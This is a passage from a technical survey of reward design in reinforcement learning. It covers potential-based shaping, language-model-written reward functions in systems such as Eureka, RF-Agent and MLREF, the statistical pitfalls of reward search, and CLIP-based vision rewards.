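In an episode that stops after $N$ steps, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ doesn't vanish, and the agent has some control over where the episode stops, so shaping can change which ending it prefers. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the agent chooses between two final states, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with no reward and a potential of 1,000. If the agent starts from a state with potential 0 and reaches either final state in one step, the totals are $100 + 10\gamma$ and $1000\gamma$, so it prefers the state with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99 (about 0.1).

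Setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode stops, including when time runs out, solves the problem. The state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it without stopping. In the key-and-door task, an agent still holding the key at the time limit therefore has to give back the 0.5. Leaving out the added term on the last step does not solve the problem, because the states just before the end can have equally misleading potentials.

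Without discounting, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reach an end state, where no further rewards are possible, and that the potential there be zero. With discounting, the added term must use the same discount factor as the learning algorithm.

Sources differ on whether the potential may change during training. *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes using the predicted length of a language model's answer as a potential, treats a fixed potential as a condition of the standard guarantee. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps improving its potential throughout training, relying on a later proof by Devlin and Kudenko that covers changing potentials. Both positions are consistent with the telescoping sum, whose terms cancel as long as the number added when the agent enters a state equals the number subtracted when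 it leaves. If an update changes the number in between, a remainder is left.

### What a potential does for learning

Although the added rewards always sum to the same constant, they help because some arrive before the agent reaches the square. An agent that has never reached the square still receives 0.495 when it first picks up the key, so the learning algorithm can immediately make that action more likely.

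Q-learning keeps a table of estimated returns and corrects it after every step. For this algorithm, Zhang and colleagues restate a result that Wiewiora proved in 2003. Given the same experience, an agent with the added term learns exactly what it would learn without the term if its table entries for each state $s$ started out higher by $\Phi(s)$. A potential therefore works like a first guess about how good each state is, which the agent corrects as it learns.

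The best possible guess is the true value of each state, meaning the return that an optimal policy would get from there. In a grid world where each step costs 1 and moves succeed 80% of the time, Klassen gives the estimate

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{\text{distance to the goal}}{0.8}$$

If the agent also has to collect flags in order, the estimate uses the fraction of flags it has yet to collect and the approximate length of the whole trip.

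The theorem holds even for a badly chosen potential, but it only concerns which policies are optimal, not how long an agent takes to find one. A potential that rises towards a dead end doesn't change the optimal policy, but it still sends the agent the wrong way at first, and the agent may not recover before training stops. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* notes that the theory doesn't help designers find a suitable potential, which is the part they find hard.

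### Language models that write bonuses

Wang and colleagues let a language model write any reward code, and its rewards come with no such guarantee. They tested the rewards on nine MiniGrid tasks and four simulated robot tasks. In the main experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the rewards. Its code could use the agent's observation and action, a few named facts such as what the agent is carrying, and a dictionary that lasts for one episode.

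In the *one-shot* condition, an agent trained on the first reward the model wrote. In the *refined* condition, an agent first trained for 500 episodes as a probe. The model then rewrote the reward using its own code, the success rate, the mean reward and an automatic diagnosis. This cycle ran up to three times and stopped early if the probe reached 95% success. A new agent then trained on the final reward for the full 3,000 episodes. For most results, the model wrote a separate reward for each of the ten seeds.

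Wang and colleagues sorted the faulty rewards into three types. In *reward flooding*, small rewards at every step add up until they outweigh the reward for the task. The 0.02 reward for moving forward is an example. Another reward gave 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, which can add up to 1 over a long episode, whereas a potential for holding the key penalizes the agent for waiting.

*Misread interfaces* were about as common. The model confused the numbers that stand for actions or used facts the environment didn't provide. *Weak shaping*, in which the bonuses are too small to guide the agent, was rarer and harder to distinguish from ordinary training failures.

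The automatic diagnosis warned of flooding if the mean reward was above 0.5 while fewer than 20% of episodes succeeded, and of weak shaping if the mean reward was below 0.1 and fewer than 10% succeeded. For one seed of the key-and-door task, the reward for holding the key led to 29% success in the probe. The model replaced that reward with a bonus for getting further across the map than before, which raised success to 67%. Another revision reached 78%, and the agent trained on the final version succeeded 99% of the time.

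| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, eight-by-eight grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

DoorKey is the key-and-door task, and KeyCorridor and UnlockPickup also involve keys and locked doors. In LavaGap, the agent must cross a small room through a gap in a strip of lava. It learned to do this fairly often with the sparse reward alone, and the model's rewards made its performance worse. Refinement recovered only part of that drop.

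The one-shot average of 58.3% on DoorKey has a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, so most agents must have ended up near 0% or near 100%. To test whether the reward or luck in training caused this spread, Wang and colleagues trained agents on one of the rewards with ten different seeds, and the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. They also trained an agent on every combination of five rewards and five seeds. On this task, the choice of reward explained an estimated 96% of the variation, with a wide interval of 66% to 100%.

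Longer training did not explain the gain either. Agents without refinement that trained for the same total number of episodes reached 4.7% with no shaping and 57.9% with one-shot rewards.

### How much the diagnosis contributed

The refined prompts included the diagnosis and a fixed list of common mistakes, such as adding rewards for every step. Wang and colleagues removed these parts one at a time.

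| Feedback to the model | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, list of mistakes and diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Numbers and list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |

On KeyCorridor, seeing the numbers and trying again worked no better than no shaping. Adding the fixed list recovered most of the gain. The diagnosis may have added something more, but with ten seeds the differences between the top two rows could be due to chance. On DoorKey, much of the difference comes from a single seed with 1% success.

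A fixed list of mistakes can go into the first prompt because it needs no probe training. In a stricter comparison, Wang and colleagues included the list there, along with full documentation of the environment, and added two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In each pair of runs, the one-shot and refined versions started from the same reward function and used the same training seed.

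| Model | DoorKey, one-shot → refined | KeyCorridor, one-shot → refined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% → 94.6% | 52.1% → 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% → 99.9% | 84.2% → 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% → 99.6% | 62.7% → 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The strongest case for refinement is Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, where it improved four of the ten runs and left the other six unchanged. Ten runs are too few to rule out a useful effect. But Haiku's one-shot results were about 21 points higher on both tasks than with the original prompt, and every reward in the comparison passed an automatic check for misused actions and undocumented facts. Good documentation and a few warnings appear to prevent many of the errors that refinement was meant to fix.

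The diagnosis also raised false alarms. In a small test with three seeds, removing the flooding detector raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. An agent that has collected its bonuses and is still learning the rest of the task can have a high reward and a low success rate, just like one that walks in circles. Two running and hopping tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero next to a mean reward of about 2,000 and wrongly reported reward hacking in every round. The model responded by removing useful reward terms.

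Wang and colleagues replaced the detector on these tasks with a check for falling or stagnant returns. This stopped the false warnings but did not reliably improve performance. The hopping robot mainly needed more training. It scored 882 without shaping, compared with 525 for the original refinement method over the same total number of episodes.

The KeyCorridor result is unstable. The full method reached 86.7% in the main experiment, but only 55.2% in a later run with five seeds. In that run, success rose to 86.8% when the model and its code had no access to text descriptions of events such as opening a door. Wang and colleagues suspect that these descriptions led the model to write overly specific rules.

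Training briefly on three independent rewards and keeping the best was also competitive, with 92.3% on DoorKey and 60.1% on KeyCorridor. The differences from refinement were not significant. The study gives good evidence that unguided one-shot rewards are unreliable on tasks like these, but much weaker evidence that diagnosing them works better than a good prompt or a small search.

### Progress scores as potentials

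Instead of hoping that a model's bonuses are harmless, a designer can ask the model for a potential and let a fixed formula turn it into a reward. Zhang and colleagues do this in PRM4RL, their system for splitting tasks into subtasks. GPT-4o also writes a function that scores overall progress, and the agent receives

$$R = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \text{bonus if } s' \text{ meets the success condition}$$

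The model's function provides only $\Phi$. If its estimate of a state's progress is wrong, the agent may learn more slowly, but the best policy is still the one that earns the success bonus.

To test whether the formula mattered, Zhang and colleagues also trained agents that received the progress score itself as their reward. The success rate rose at first and then fell, while the reward per episode kept rising, probably because agents could collect more reward by not finishing the task. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying forever in a state with a progress score of 0.9 gives a total discounted reward of 90, which is more than an agent would get by finishing unless the reward for success is very large. In another comparison, agents that received the same subtask descriptions but an expert's dense reward did clearly worse than agents with the progress-based reward.

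Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, apply the same formula to real robots. Their Dopamine-Reward method trains a vision-language model to estimate progress from camera images, and their Dopamine-RL method uses the estimate as a potential. They also analyse a tempting shortcut, which is to reward the plain increase in progress, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, without the discount factor. In an endless episode, the return is then

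$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1 - \gamma)\left[\Phi(s_1) + \gamma\Phi(s_2) + \gamma^2\Phi(s_3) + \dots\right]$$

The agent is paid for the time it spends in states with high progress. Tan and colleagues call this the *semantic trap*.

For example, suppose a robot has reached a progress score of 0.9 and has one risky move left. Success raises progress to 1, but failure puts the object out of reach and drops progress to 0 permanently. If the reward is the change in progress, the robot gets 0.1 for success, −0.9 for failure and 0 for waiting, so trying the move is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 90%. An extra reward of 1 for success lowers this threshold to 45%.

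With the discount factor included and the potential set to zero at the end, the robot receives −0.009 for each step it waits, which adds up to −0.9. A failed attempt also gives −0.9, and a successful one gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The robot should therefore try however small the chance of success, just as it should when the only reward is for finishing.

On three real-robot tasks, the full system succeeded 85.0% of the time. Without the policy-preserving form of the reward, success fell to 41.3%, and the robots tended to reach a nearly finished state and stay there.

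On ten simulated tasks, the final success rate was almost the same as with a sparse reward (81.0% and 79.9%), but the agents needed 395 episodes instead of 560 to get most of the way to their final success rate. This is expected from an addition that speeds up learning without changing the goal. On eight real-world tasks, the gap in success rate was much larger (95.2% against 68.0%), but the sparse-reward baseline there used a different learning algorithm, which may explain part of the gap.

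### A wrong base reward stays wrong

The theorem compares the reward with the added term to the reward without it, so if the original reward favours the wrong behaviour, the new one favours it just as much. If the humanoid with the package earns its base reward whenever the package arrives, no potential that encourages walking up to the package or standing behind it will make throwing it a worse strategy. Turning a safety penalty into a potential can even cancel the penalty. If the potential is lower near lava, the agent loses reward on approaching and, after discounting, regains the same amount on leaving, so the best policy keeps only as much distance from the lava as the base reward alone justifies.

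In Zhang and colleagues' system, the base reward is a bonus for meeting a success condition, so the guarantee is only as good as that condition. Tan and colleagues wanted their robots to practise without a person watching, so they also used the progress model to detect success. The robot receives the success reward of 1 as soon as its estimated progress reaches 0.95. An error in the estimate at an intermediate stage affects only the potential and does not change the optimal policy. But if the model gives a score of 0.95 when the cap is resting on the pen and has not been pushed on, the error is in the base reward, and leaving the cap loose becomes an optimal way to finish.

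Tan and colleagues found such errors when they had the model classify 180 recordings of real robots as successes, partial successes or failures, and it got 13 wrong. They also warn that a robot in training will reach situations unlike any in the model's training data, where the score may be wrongly high. As an optional safeguard, the system makes two estimates of progress, one by comparing the current images with the start and one by comparing them with the goal, and largely ignores the new estimate when the two disagree. This would not catch an error that affects both comparisons equally.

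## Searching for a better reward by training agents

Potential-based shaping stops a poor bonus from changing the task, but it doesn't help a designer find a good one. The direct way is to write many candidate rewards, train an agent on each and keep the one that produces the best behaviour. Most systems that do this with a language model build on Eureka, by Ma and colleagues.

### Eureka's loop

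In simplified form, one Eureka search is:

```
prompt = task description + environment code + general instructions
repeat 5 times:
    GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions from the prompt
    train one agent on each and score it with the success measure
    best = the highest-scoring of the 16
    if best beats every earlier reward: save it
    prompt = instructions + best + summary of its training
return the saved reward
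```

The environment code is the part of the simulator's source that computes the agent's observations. A script extracts it, so nobody has to describe the variables or write an example reward.

GPT-4 writes the 16 candidate rewards independently. Some crash, but even if each had a 50% chance of crashing, the chance of all 16 crashing would be 1 in 65,536. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one reward in the first batch ran.

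Each working candidate gets one training run with PPO, using the settings that come with the task. This is practical because the simulator, Isaac Gym, runs on graphics processors (GPUs) and can make training up to a thousand times faster.

The success measure alone doesn't show why a reward failed, so every candidate must return its separate components along with the total. During training, Eureka records each component and the success measure at regular intervals, then adds these numbers to the next prompt with advice on how to interpret them. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. If a component barely changes, the agent isn't managing to optimise it, and GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one component is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should shrink it.

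The new prompt contains only the best reward from the latest batch, even if an earlier batch had a better one. A bad batch can therefore set the search back, although the program still returns the best reward from all batches.

Ma and colleagues give an example in which a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4's first version of the reward function added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so the reward was higher when the fingertips were farther from the object. Later versions replaced this term with exp(−10*d*), which is highest when the distance *d* is zero, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. But the penalty is 0.2 just above the speed limit and less than 0.002 when the object spins one unit faster, so the hand can avoid it by spinning the object very fast. Eureka only checks how well an agent performs after training on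 the whole function, not whether each term does what its name suggests.

A search of five rounds produces 80 candidates. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task and used the best result, for a total of 400 candidates and nearly as many training runs per task. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, so one task took less than 40 GPU-days and all 29 took less than 1,160.

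### Results and ablations

Nine of the 29 tasks come from Isaac Gym and range from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. The other 20 involve a pair of simulated hands. Both benchmarks include dense rewards written by the researchers who designed the tasks. Eureka's rewards did at least as well as these on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 hand tasks. The abstract's claim that Eureka outperforms experts on 83% of the tasks is based on these results and counts ties.

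To average over tasks with different units, Ma and colleagues use a normalised score:

$$\frac{\text{Eureka} - \text{sparse}}{|\text{human} - \text{sparse}|}$$

"Sparse" is the result of training directly on the success measure. A score of 1 means Eureka's reward did as well as the human one. The average gain over the human rewards was 52%. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, because a few tasks had extremely large scores.

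They then changed parts of the method:

- Without the summary of components, the average score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on robots with many joints.
- With 32 first drafts and no revision, Eureka did worse than with two rounds of 16. This comparison doesn't show whether five rounds also beat 80 first drafts.
- With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, scores fell but still matched or exceeded the human rewards on most Isaac Gym tasks.
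- On a selection of hand tasks, starting from the human reward gave better results than either the human reward or ordinary Eureka. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them.

Eureka also produced a reward for spinning a pen between the fingers of a simulated hand, a task with no expert reward to compare against. An agent first used this reward to learn to turn the pen to random orientations, and then to follow the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. It completed many spins in a row, while an agent trained only on the sequence didn't complete any.

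### Is the comparison with experts fair?

The human rewards probably went through some trial and error, but nobody tried 400 variants of each under the conditions of this experiment, which favours Eureka. But the PPO settings were chosen to make the human rewards work well, and Ma and colleagues left them unchanged for Eureka's rewards.

Nobody has measured how large these two effects are. The experiment shows that a large search can usually match or improve on the reward that comes with a benchmark, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-4 designs rewards better than an expert does. Testing that would require giving the expert's reward the same number of training runs, for instance to tune its weights. The searches that started from human rewards come closest to such a test, and they improved those rewards substantially.

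More attempts also increase *selection bias*, the tendency of the highest score to overstate true quality because of luck. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and training adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each score. The highest score will then exceed the true quality by about $1.8\sigma$ on average with 16 candidates, $2.4\sigma$ with 80 and $3\sigma$ with 400.

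Ma and colleagues train five new agents on the final reward and report their average, which makes the final score less dependent on luck. But if the search chose a mediocre reward because of a lucky run, retraining doesn't correct that choice. For every method, an agent's score is its best result at ten points during training. This helps rewards whose results fluctuate, and Eureka's training curves were less smooth than those of the human rewards.

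### Trees, weights and reusable modules

Eureka forgets every reward except the latest best. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, keep all of them in a tree, where each node holds a reward, the idea behind it, its score and a summary of its training. To decide which reward to develop next, their program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

$$\frac{Q - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\log(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N}} + v\right)$$

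$Q$ reflects the scores of a reward and its descendants, and $N$ counts how often the search has visited it. The square root is large for branches with few visits. The term $v$ is based on the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level agent. This helps early in a search, when most scores are close to zero. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks over time, so the search explores first and later concentrates on the best branches.

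At the end of the path, the language model writes new rewards by changing a reward's structure or weights, borrowing components from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, reasoning about the series of revisions along the path, or trying something deliberately different.

Gao and colleagues compared their method, RF-Agent, with Eureka on seven Isaac Gym tasks, giving each method 80 candidates. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, the average normalised score was 1.70 for RF-Agent and 0.63 for Eureka. With GPT-4o, the scores were 2.68 and 2.00.

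One task, opening a cabinet drawer, accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between RF-Agent and Eureka with GPT-4o. Agents trained on the human reward succeed at this task 11% of the time, and those trained on the sparse reward 4%, so the formula divides each method's gain over the sparse reward by 0.07. RF-Agent's success rate of 79% therefore gives a score of 10.7, and Eureka's 52% gives 6.9. Without the drawer task, RF-Agent averages 1.34 and Eureka 1.19 with GPT-4o, and about 1.25 and 0.83 with GPT-4o-mini. The tree seems to help, but mainly with the weaker model.

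Language models are better at choosing a reward's terms than at setting their weights. *R\** (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) handles the two tasks separately. To choose the terms, a language model revises a population of reward structures, and the program swaps components between them. To set the weights, the language model writes several critic functions that compare short segments of recorded behaviour, and the program adjusts the weights until the reward ranks the segments as the critic functions do.

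R\* uses a comparison only if at least three of five critics agree. With two possible answers, at least three always agree, so this rule excludes comparisons only if critics can also declare a tie. On eight robot tasks, agents trained with R\* learned faster and reached higher final success than those trained with Eureka.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, go further and make the individual component, or module, the thing that the search improves. A reward is a weighted sum of modules from a pool that lasts for the whole search:

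$$R(s,a) = \sum_k w_k\, m_k(s,a)$$

In each round, the language model proposes three revised versions of the pool by adding, deleting or rewriting modules. The program trains an agent on a reward from each version, discards the versions that score too far below the best result so far, and merges the modules of the rest. If no version is good enough, it goes back to the previous pool, so a bad round can't undo earlier progress as it can in Eureka.

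The weights combine the language model's judgement with the correlation between a module's reward and the agent's success during training. This correlation is weak evidence that the module is useful, since its reward may rise because the agent is improving for other reasons.

Liu and colleagues reran Eureka and RF-Agent with the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and about 80 training runs per task for each method. The first and third rows below are their averages. The second row is the first row's average without the drawer task.

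| Tasks | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Isaac Gym tasks, normalised score | 2.14 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| The same without the drawer | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.56 |
| Ten two-handed tasks, success rate | 66.4% | 65.1% | 70.8% |

MLREF opened the drawer 99.7% of the time, compared with 70.1% for RF-Agent and 39.7% for Eureka. But on the other six tasks, the oldest and simplest method has the highest average. MLREF had the best result on only two of the ten two-handed tasks. The reported spreads come from five training runs on each final reward, so they don't measure how much the results would change if someone repeated the searches.

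Changing the language model lowered MLREF's score more than removing any single part of the method. On three tasks, MLREF kept 73.2% of its full score without the module pool, 63.9% without the weight optimisation, and 53.3% without the model's written analysis of the task and of earlier results. It kept 40.9% when GPT-4o replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

### Searching with fewer training runs

Training uses most of the compute in a search, so some methods try to reject bad rewards without training on them. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called CARD, which trains an agent on the first reward and records its successful and failed attempts. When the language model revises the reward, CARD scores these recordings with the new version. If the successes don't usually score higher than the failures, CARD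 skips training and returns the comparison to the language model.

CARD generates one reward per round for two rounds, while Eureka generates 16 per round for five. On ten of 12 robot-arm tasks, CARD's rewards did about as well as expert rewards or better, and on three of those ten they did clearly better.

The check can miss one of the most common faults in a reward, which is that the agent gets more in total by failing slowly than by succeeding quickly. Successful attempts tend to be shorter, so CARD compares the average reward per step rather than the total. Suppose a success takes 50 steps at 0.6 per step and a failure lasts 200 steps at 0.5. The reward passes because 0.6 is more than 0.5, but ignoring discounting, the agent gets 100 by failing and only 30 by succeeding. Comparing totals as well would detect this, but neither comparison can detect an exploit that doesn't appear in the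 recordings.

Reusing experience can also reduce how much new experience agents must collect. *LaRes* keeps a population of reward functions written by a language model and stores the agents' experience in one shared buffer. A reward function doesn't affect what happens when an agent takes a given action in a given state, so a program can take a step recorded under one reward function and calculate the reward another would have given. This only helps learning algorithms that can use old experience. It doesn't help PPO, the algorithm Eureka uses, because PPO learns from fresh experience.

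ORSO divides the training budget differently. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes it as balancing the exploration of uncertain candidate rewards against the development of promising ones. According to *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026), it alternates between selecting rewards and training policies, so it doesn't have to finish training on every candidate before choosing. Any such scheme may drop a reward that produces slow progress at first but would have turned out best.

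### When nobody supplies a success measure

All these searches need a way to tell which agent did best. Eureka needs a formula for this, which may be hard to write for a goal such as "run with a natural gait".

Ma and colleagues therefore also tested a version with human feedback. GPT-4 writes one reward at a time, and a person watches the trained agent and describes in everyday language what should change. This comment replaces the automatic summary. They tried this version on only one behaviour, teaching a humanoid to run. Twenty students who had no part in the research compared a video of this humanoid with one of the best humanoid from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the one trained with human feedback, although it ran somewhat slower. The ordinary search had optimised speed, the success measure for this task, at the expense of a safer, steadier gait.

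Cardenoso and Caarls's system, LEARN-Opt, uses the language model to judge the rewards. It starts from written descriptions of the robot and the goal. The model writes three programs, each of which measures some aspect of the recorded behaviour and ranks the agents by it. The programs then vote on the best reward. In a separate test, Cardenoso and Caarls compared the rewards chosen this way with those chosen by human-written measures. Using more programs improved the agreement, with little gain beyond three, but giving each program more measurements made it worse.

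In one comparison, LEARN-Opt and Eureka each ran ten times on each of five tasks, including making a four-legged robot run forwards. Each search used the small model GPT-4.1-nano and tried 40 candidate rewards. All training during a search used the same random seed, which fixes the random choices in a training run. New agents were then trained on each search's final reward, using that seed and four new ones.

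| Reward | Average speed, search seed | Average speed, new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Human reward from the benchmark | not reported | 7.04 |
| Eureka | 5.28 | 5.55 |
| LEARN-Opt | 6.27 | 5.30 |
| LEARN-Opt with a human-written measure | 8.12 | 7.01 |

The version with a human-written measure seems to beat the benchmark's reward by a wide margin on the search seed, but its advantage disappears on new seeds. The measure still raised the average on new seeds and reduced the standard deviation between searches from 2.5 to 0.41.

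On all five tasks, the average LEARN-Opt or Eureka search produced a worse reward than the benchmark's own. The best of ten searches often did better, and on the running task LEARN-Opt's best reward reached 8.07. But Cardenoso and Caarls picked the best search by applying their own measure to the scores on the new seeds. A user without a success measure couldn't have done this, and the scores used to pick the best search are no longer an independent test of it.

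In ROOT, a vision-language model watches recordings of each trained agent and describes how its behaviour differs from the instruction. Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent also uses such a model. Sadikoglu and colleagues keep all earlier rewards and observations in a tree, and a language model uses them to decide which reward to revise and how. The seven tasks include making a four-legged robot trot, canter or crawl sideways like a crab.

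On three of these tasks, people preferred ROOT's results to those of earlier methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons. Without the record of earlier attempts, ROOT's average accuracy on the same three tasks fell from 51.2% to 10.7%. Accuracy was measured mostly from the timing of the robots' footfalls.

A separate panel of three vision-language models rated the final policies, but its ratings were not always reliable. LAPP, a method that learns rewards from a language model's preferences, scored 0% on the formula for trotting, which combines speed, survival, smoothness and leg coordination. The panel still gave LAPP's trot 3.94 out of 5. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that such ratings alone can't establish whether the legs move correctly.

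### Rewards that suit only one learner

A search chooses the reward that works best with one learning algorithm and one set of training settings, so the reward may overfit to them. Booth and colleagues studied this problem in hand-designed rewards. They define a reward function as overfit to a learner if it does better than some alternative with that learner but worse on average across a wider range of learners.

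They tested 5,196 reward functions in a version of the food-and-water world with episodes of 200 steps. They trained ten agents on each function with Q-learning and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. Then they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11.

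A comparison across four learning algorithms used 107 rewards written by experts. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward led to 232,055 fed steps over 5,000 episodes with the DDQN algorithm, but only 107 fed steps with A2C.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since each score averages only ten agents and many of the rewards may be about equally good. But when Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme cases with 30 to 1,000 more agents, the differences remained.

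The 92% figure for trial-and-error design quoted earlier comes from Booth and colleagues' survey of 24 experts. To see what trial and error leads to, they gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the food-and-water world. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. All but one participant shaped the reward, although the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward.

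Fifty-three percent of the final rewards favoured the wrong behaviour for at least one placement of the food and water. With some, the best strategy was to stay at the water and keep drinking. To measure overfitting, Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final one worked at least in the easiest layout. Fifteen of them (68%) had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and chose one that scored 1,031.

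Automatic search has the same weakness because it scores a reward by training one particular learner on it. It also tries far more rewards than a person does, so it is more likely to find one that happens to suit that learner. The main experiments on Eureka, RF-Agent and MLREF use PPO for both the search and the final test, so they can't show whether the rewards would work with another algorithm.

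The results on new seeds show that a search can overfit even when the algorithm stays the same. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues removed parts of MLREF, the weakened versions often chose rewards that did well during the search, which trained agents for 3,000 epochs (rounds of updates), but worse in the final test, which trained new agents for 20,000.

Someone who needs only one trained robot can keep the best policy from the search, even if the reward would fail with other seeds. Such a failure matters to anyone who wants to retrain the robot later, publish the reward as part of a benchmark or use it to compare algorithms. For these uses, the search could finish by testing its best few rewards more widely. Testing five rewards with three algorithms and three seeds takes 45 training runs, compared with 720 for all 80 candidates.

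### Counting the full cost and keeping a fair test

Published comparisons often give the size of one search, although the result may be the best of several.

| Method | Candidates per task | What chooses between them |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 400, in five searches of 80 | A given success measure |
| RF-Agent | 80 or 512, depending on the benchmark | A given success measure |
| MLREF | 81, in three searches of 27 | A given success measure |
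| LEARN-Opt | 400, in ten searches of 40 | A vote within each search, then the researchers' measure |

The resources a search uses depend on the length of each training run as well as the number of candidates. MLREF's 81 search runs total 243,000 epochs, about as many as twelve training runs of the length used in the final test. A full account would also include candidates that crashed, calls to the language model, and the time people spent writing the success measure and describing the environment.

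A useful baseline is a simpler method with the same total budget, such as training on 80 first drafts and keeping the best, or tuning the weights of the human reward. In the MiniGrid experiments of the previous section, briefly training on three independent rewards and keeping the best did about as well as refining one reward with an automatic diagnosis.

To avoid selection bias, a study needs separate seeds for the search, for choosing between finished searches and for the reported score. It should also repeat the entire search and report the average result as well as the best. Someone who can run only one search should expect the average result, which for LEARN-Opt and Eureka was worse than the human reward on all five tasks.

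New seeds can't show whether a method works on new tasks. Researchers usually develop their prompts and settings using benchmark results, so they need to hold out some tasks until the end. The language model may also have seen the benchmark during training. Ma and colleagues could argue that this was unlikely for GPT-4, because its knowledge ended in September 2021 and both benchmarks came out around then or later. That argument doesn't apply to newer models. The human rewards and the examples that Ma and colleagues published have been public for years, so a 2026 model may partly remember good rewards for these tasks instead of designing them.

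## Scoring images and video against the goal

All the reward programs described so far read variables from a simulator, but some goals have no suitable variable. When a goal is easy to describe or show but hard to compute, a designer can have a vision-language model score camera images against it. For example, a person can tell at a glance whether a cloth is folded corner to corner, but a program would have to track many points on the cloth, and a different fold would need different points. On a real robot, joint sensors give the arm's position, but usually no sensor gives the position of an object such as a cup.

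### Matching an image to a sentence

CLIP, a model from 2021, consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers), and training on captioned images makes the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this match directly as a reward, a method they call VLM-RM. If $\psi(s)$ is the camera image of state $s$ and $l$ is the sentence that describes the goal, the reward is

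$$R(s) = \frac{\text{CLIP}_L(l) \cdot \text{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))}{\lVert \text{CLIP}_L(l) \rVert \, \lVert \text{CLIP}_I(\psi(s)) \rVert}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The floor, the lighting and the robot's colour also affect the image vector, although they have nothing to do with the goal. An optional correction uses a second sentence that describes the neutral scene, such as "a humanoid robot" next to the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling". Let $\mathbf{s}$, $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ be the vectors for the image, the goal and this baseline, all scaled to length 1, and let $L$ be the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$. The corrected reward is

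$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \big\lVert \alpha \, \text{proj}_L \mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g} \big\rVert^2$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is the plain cosine again, because $\lVert \mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g} \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,\mathbf{s} \cdot \mathbf{g}$. With $\alpha = 1$, the reward depends only on the image's position along the line from "humanoid robot" to "kneeling humanoid robot". Most values in between worked better than either extreme, probably because the line misses some relevant details.

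In the main experiment, a simulated humanoid was trained on poses, each described in one sentence, with the plain cosine as the reward. It succeeded in all 100 recorded attempts at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, but never crossed its arms or stood on one leg. Standing on one leg may be impossible for this humanoid because its feet are round. The two arm poses look much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish them from it. An agent can therefore earn almost the full reward just by standing.

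The reward also depended heavily on how the scene looked. The agent knelt successfully 36% of the time with the simulator's original colours, 91% with more realistic colours, and 100% when the camera was also better placed. Of four CLIP models, only the largest produced an agent that could kneel.

### Choosing between two images

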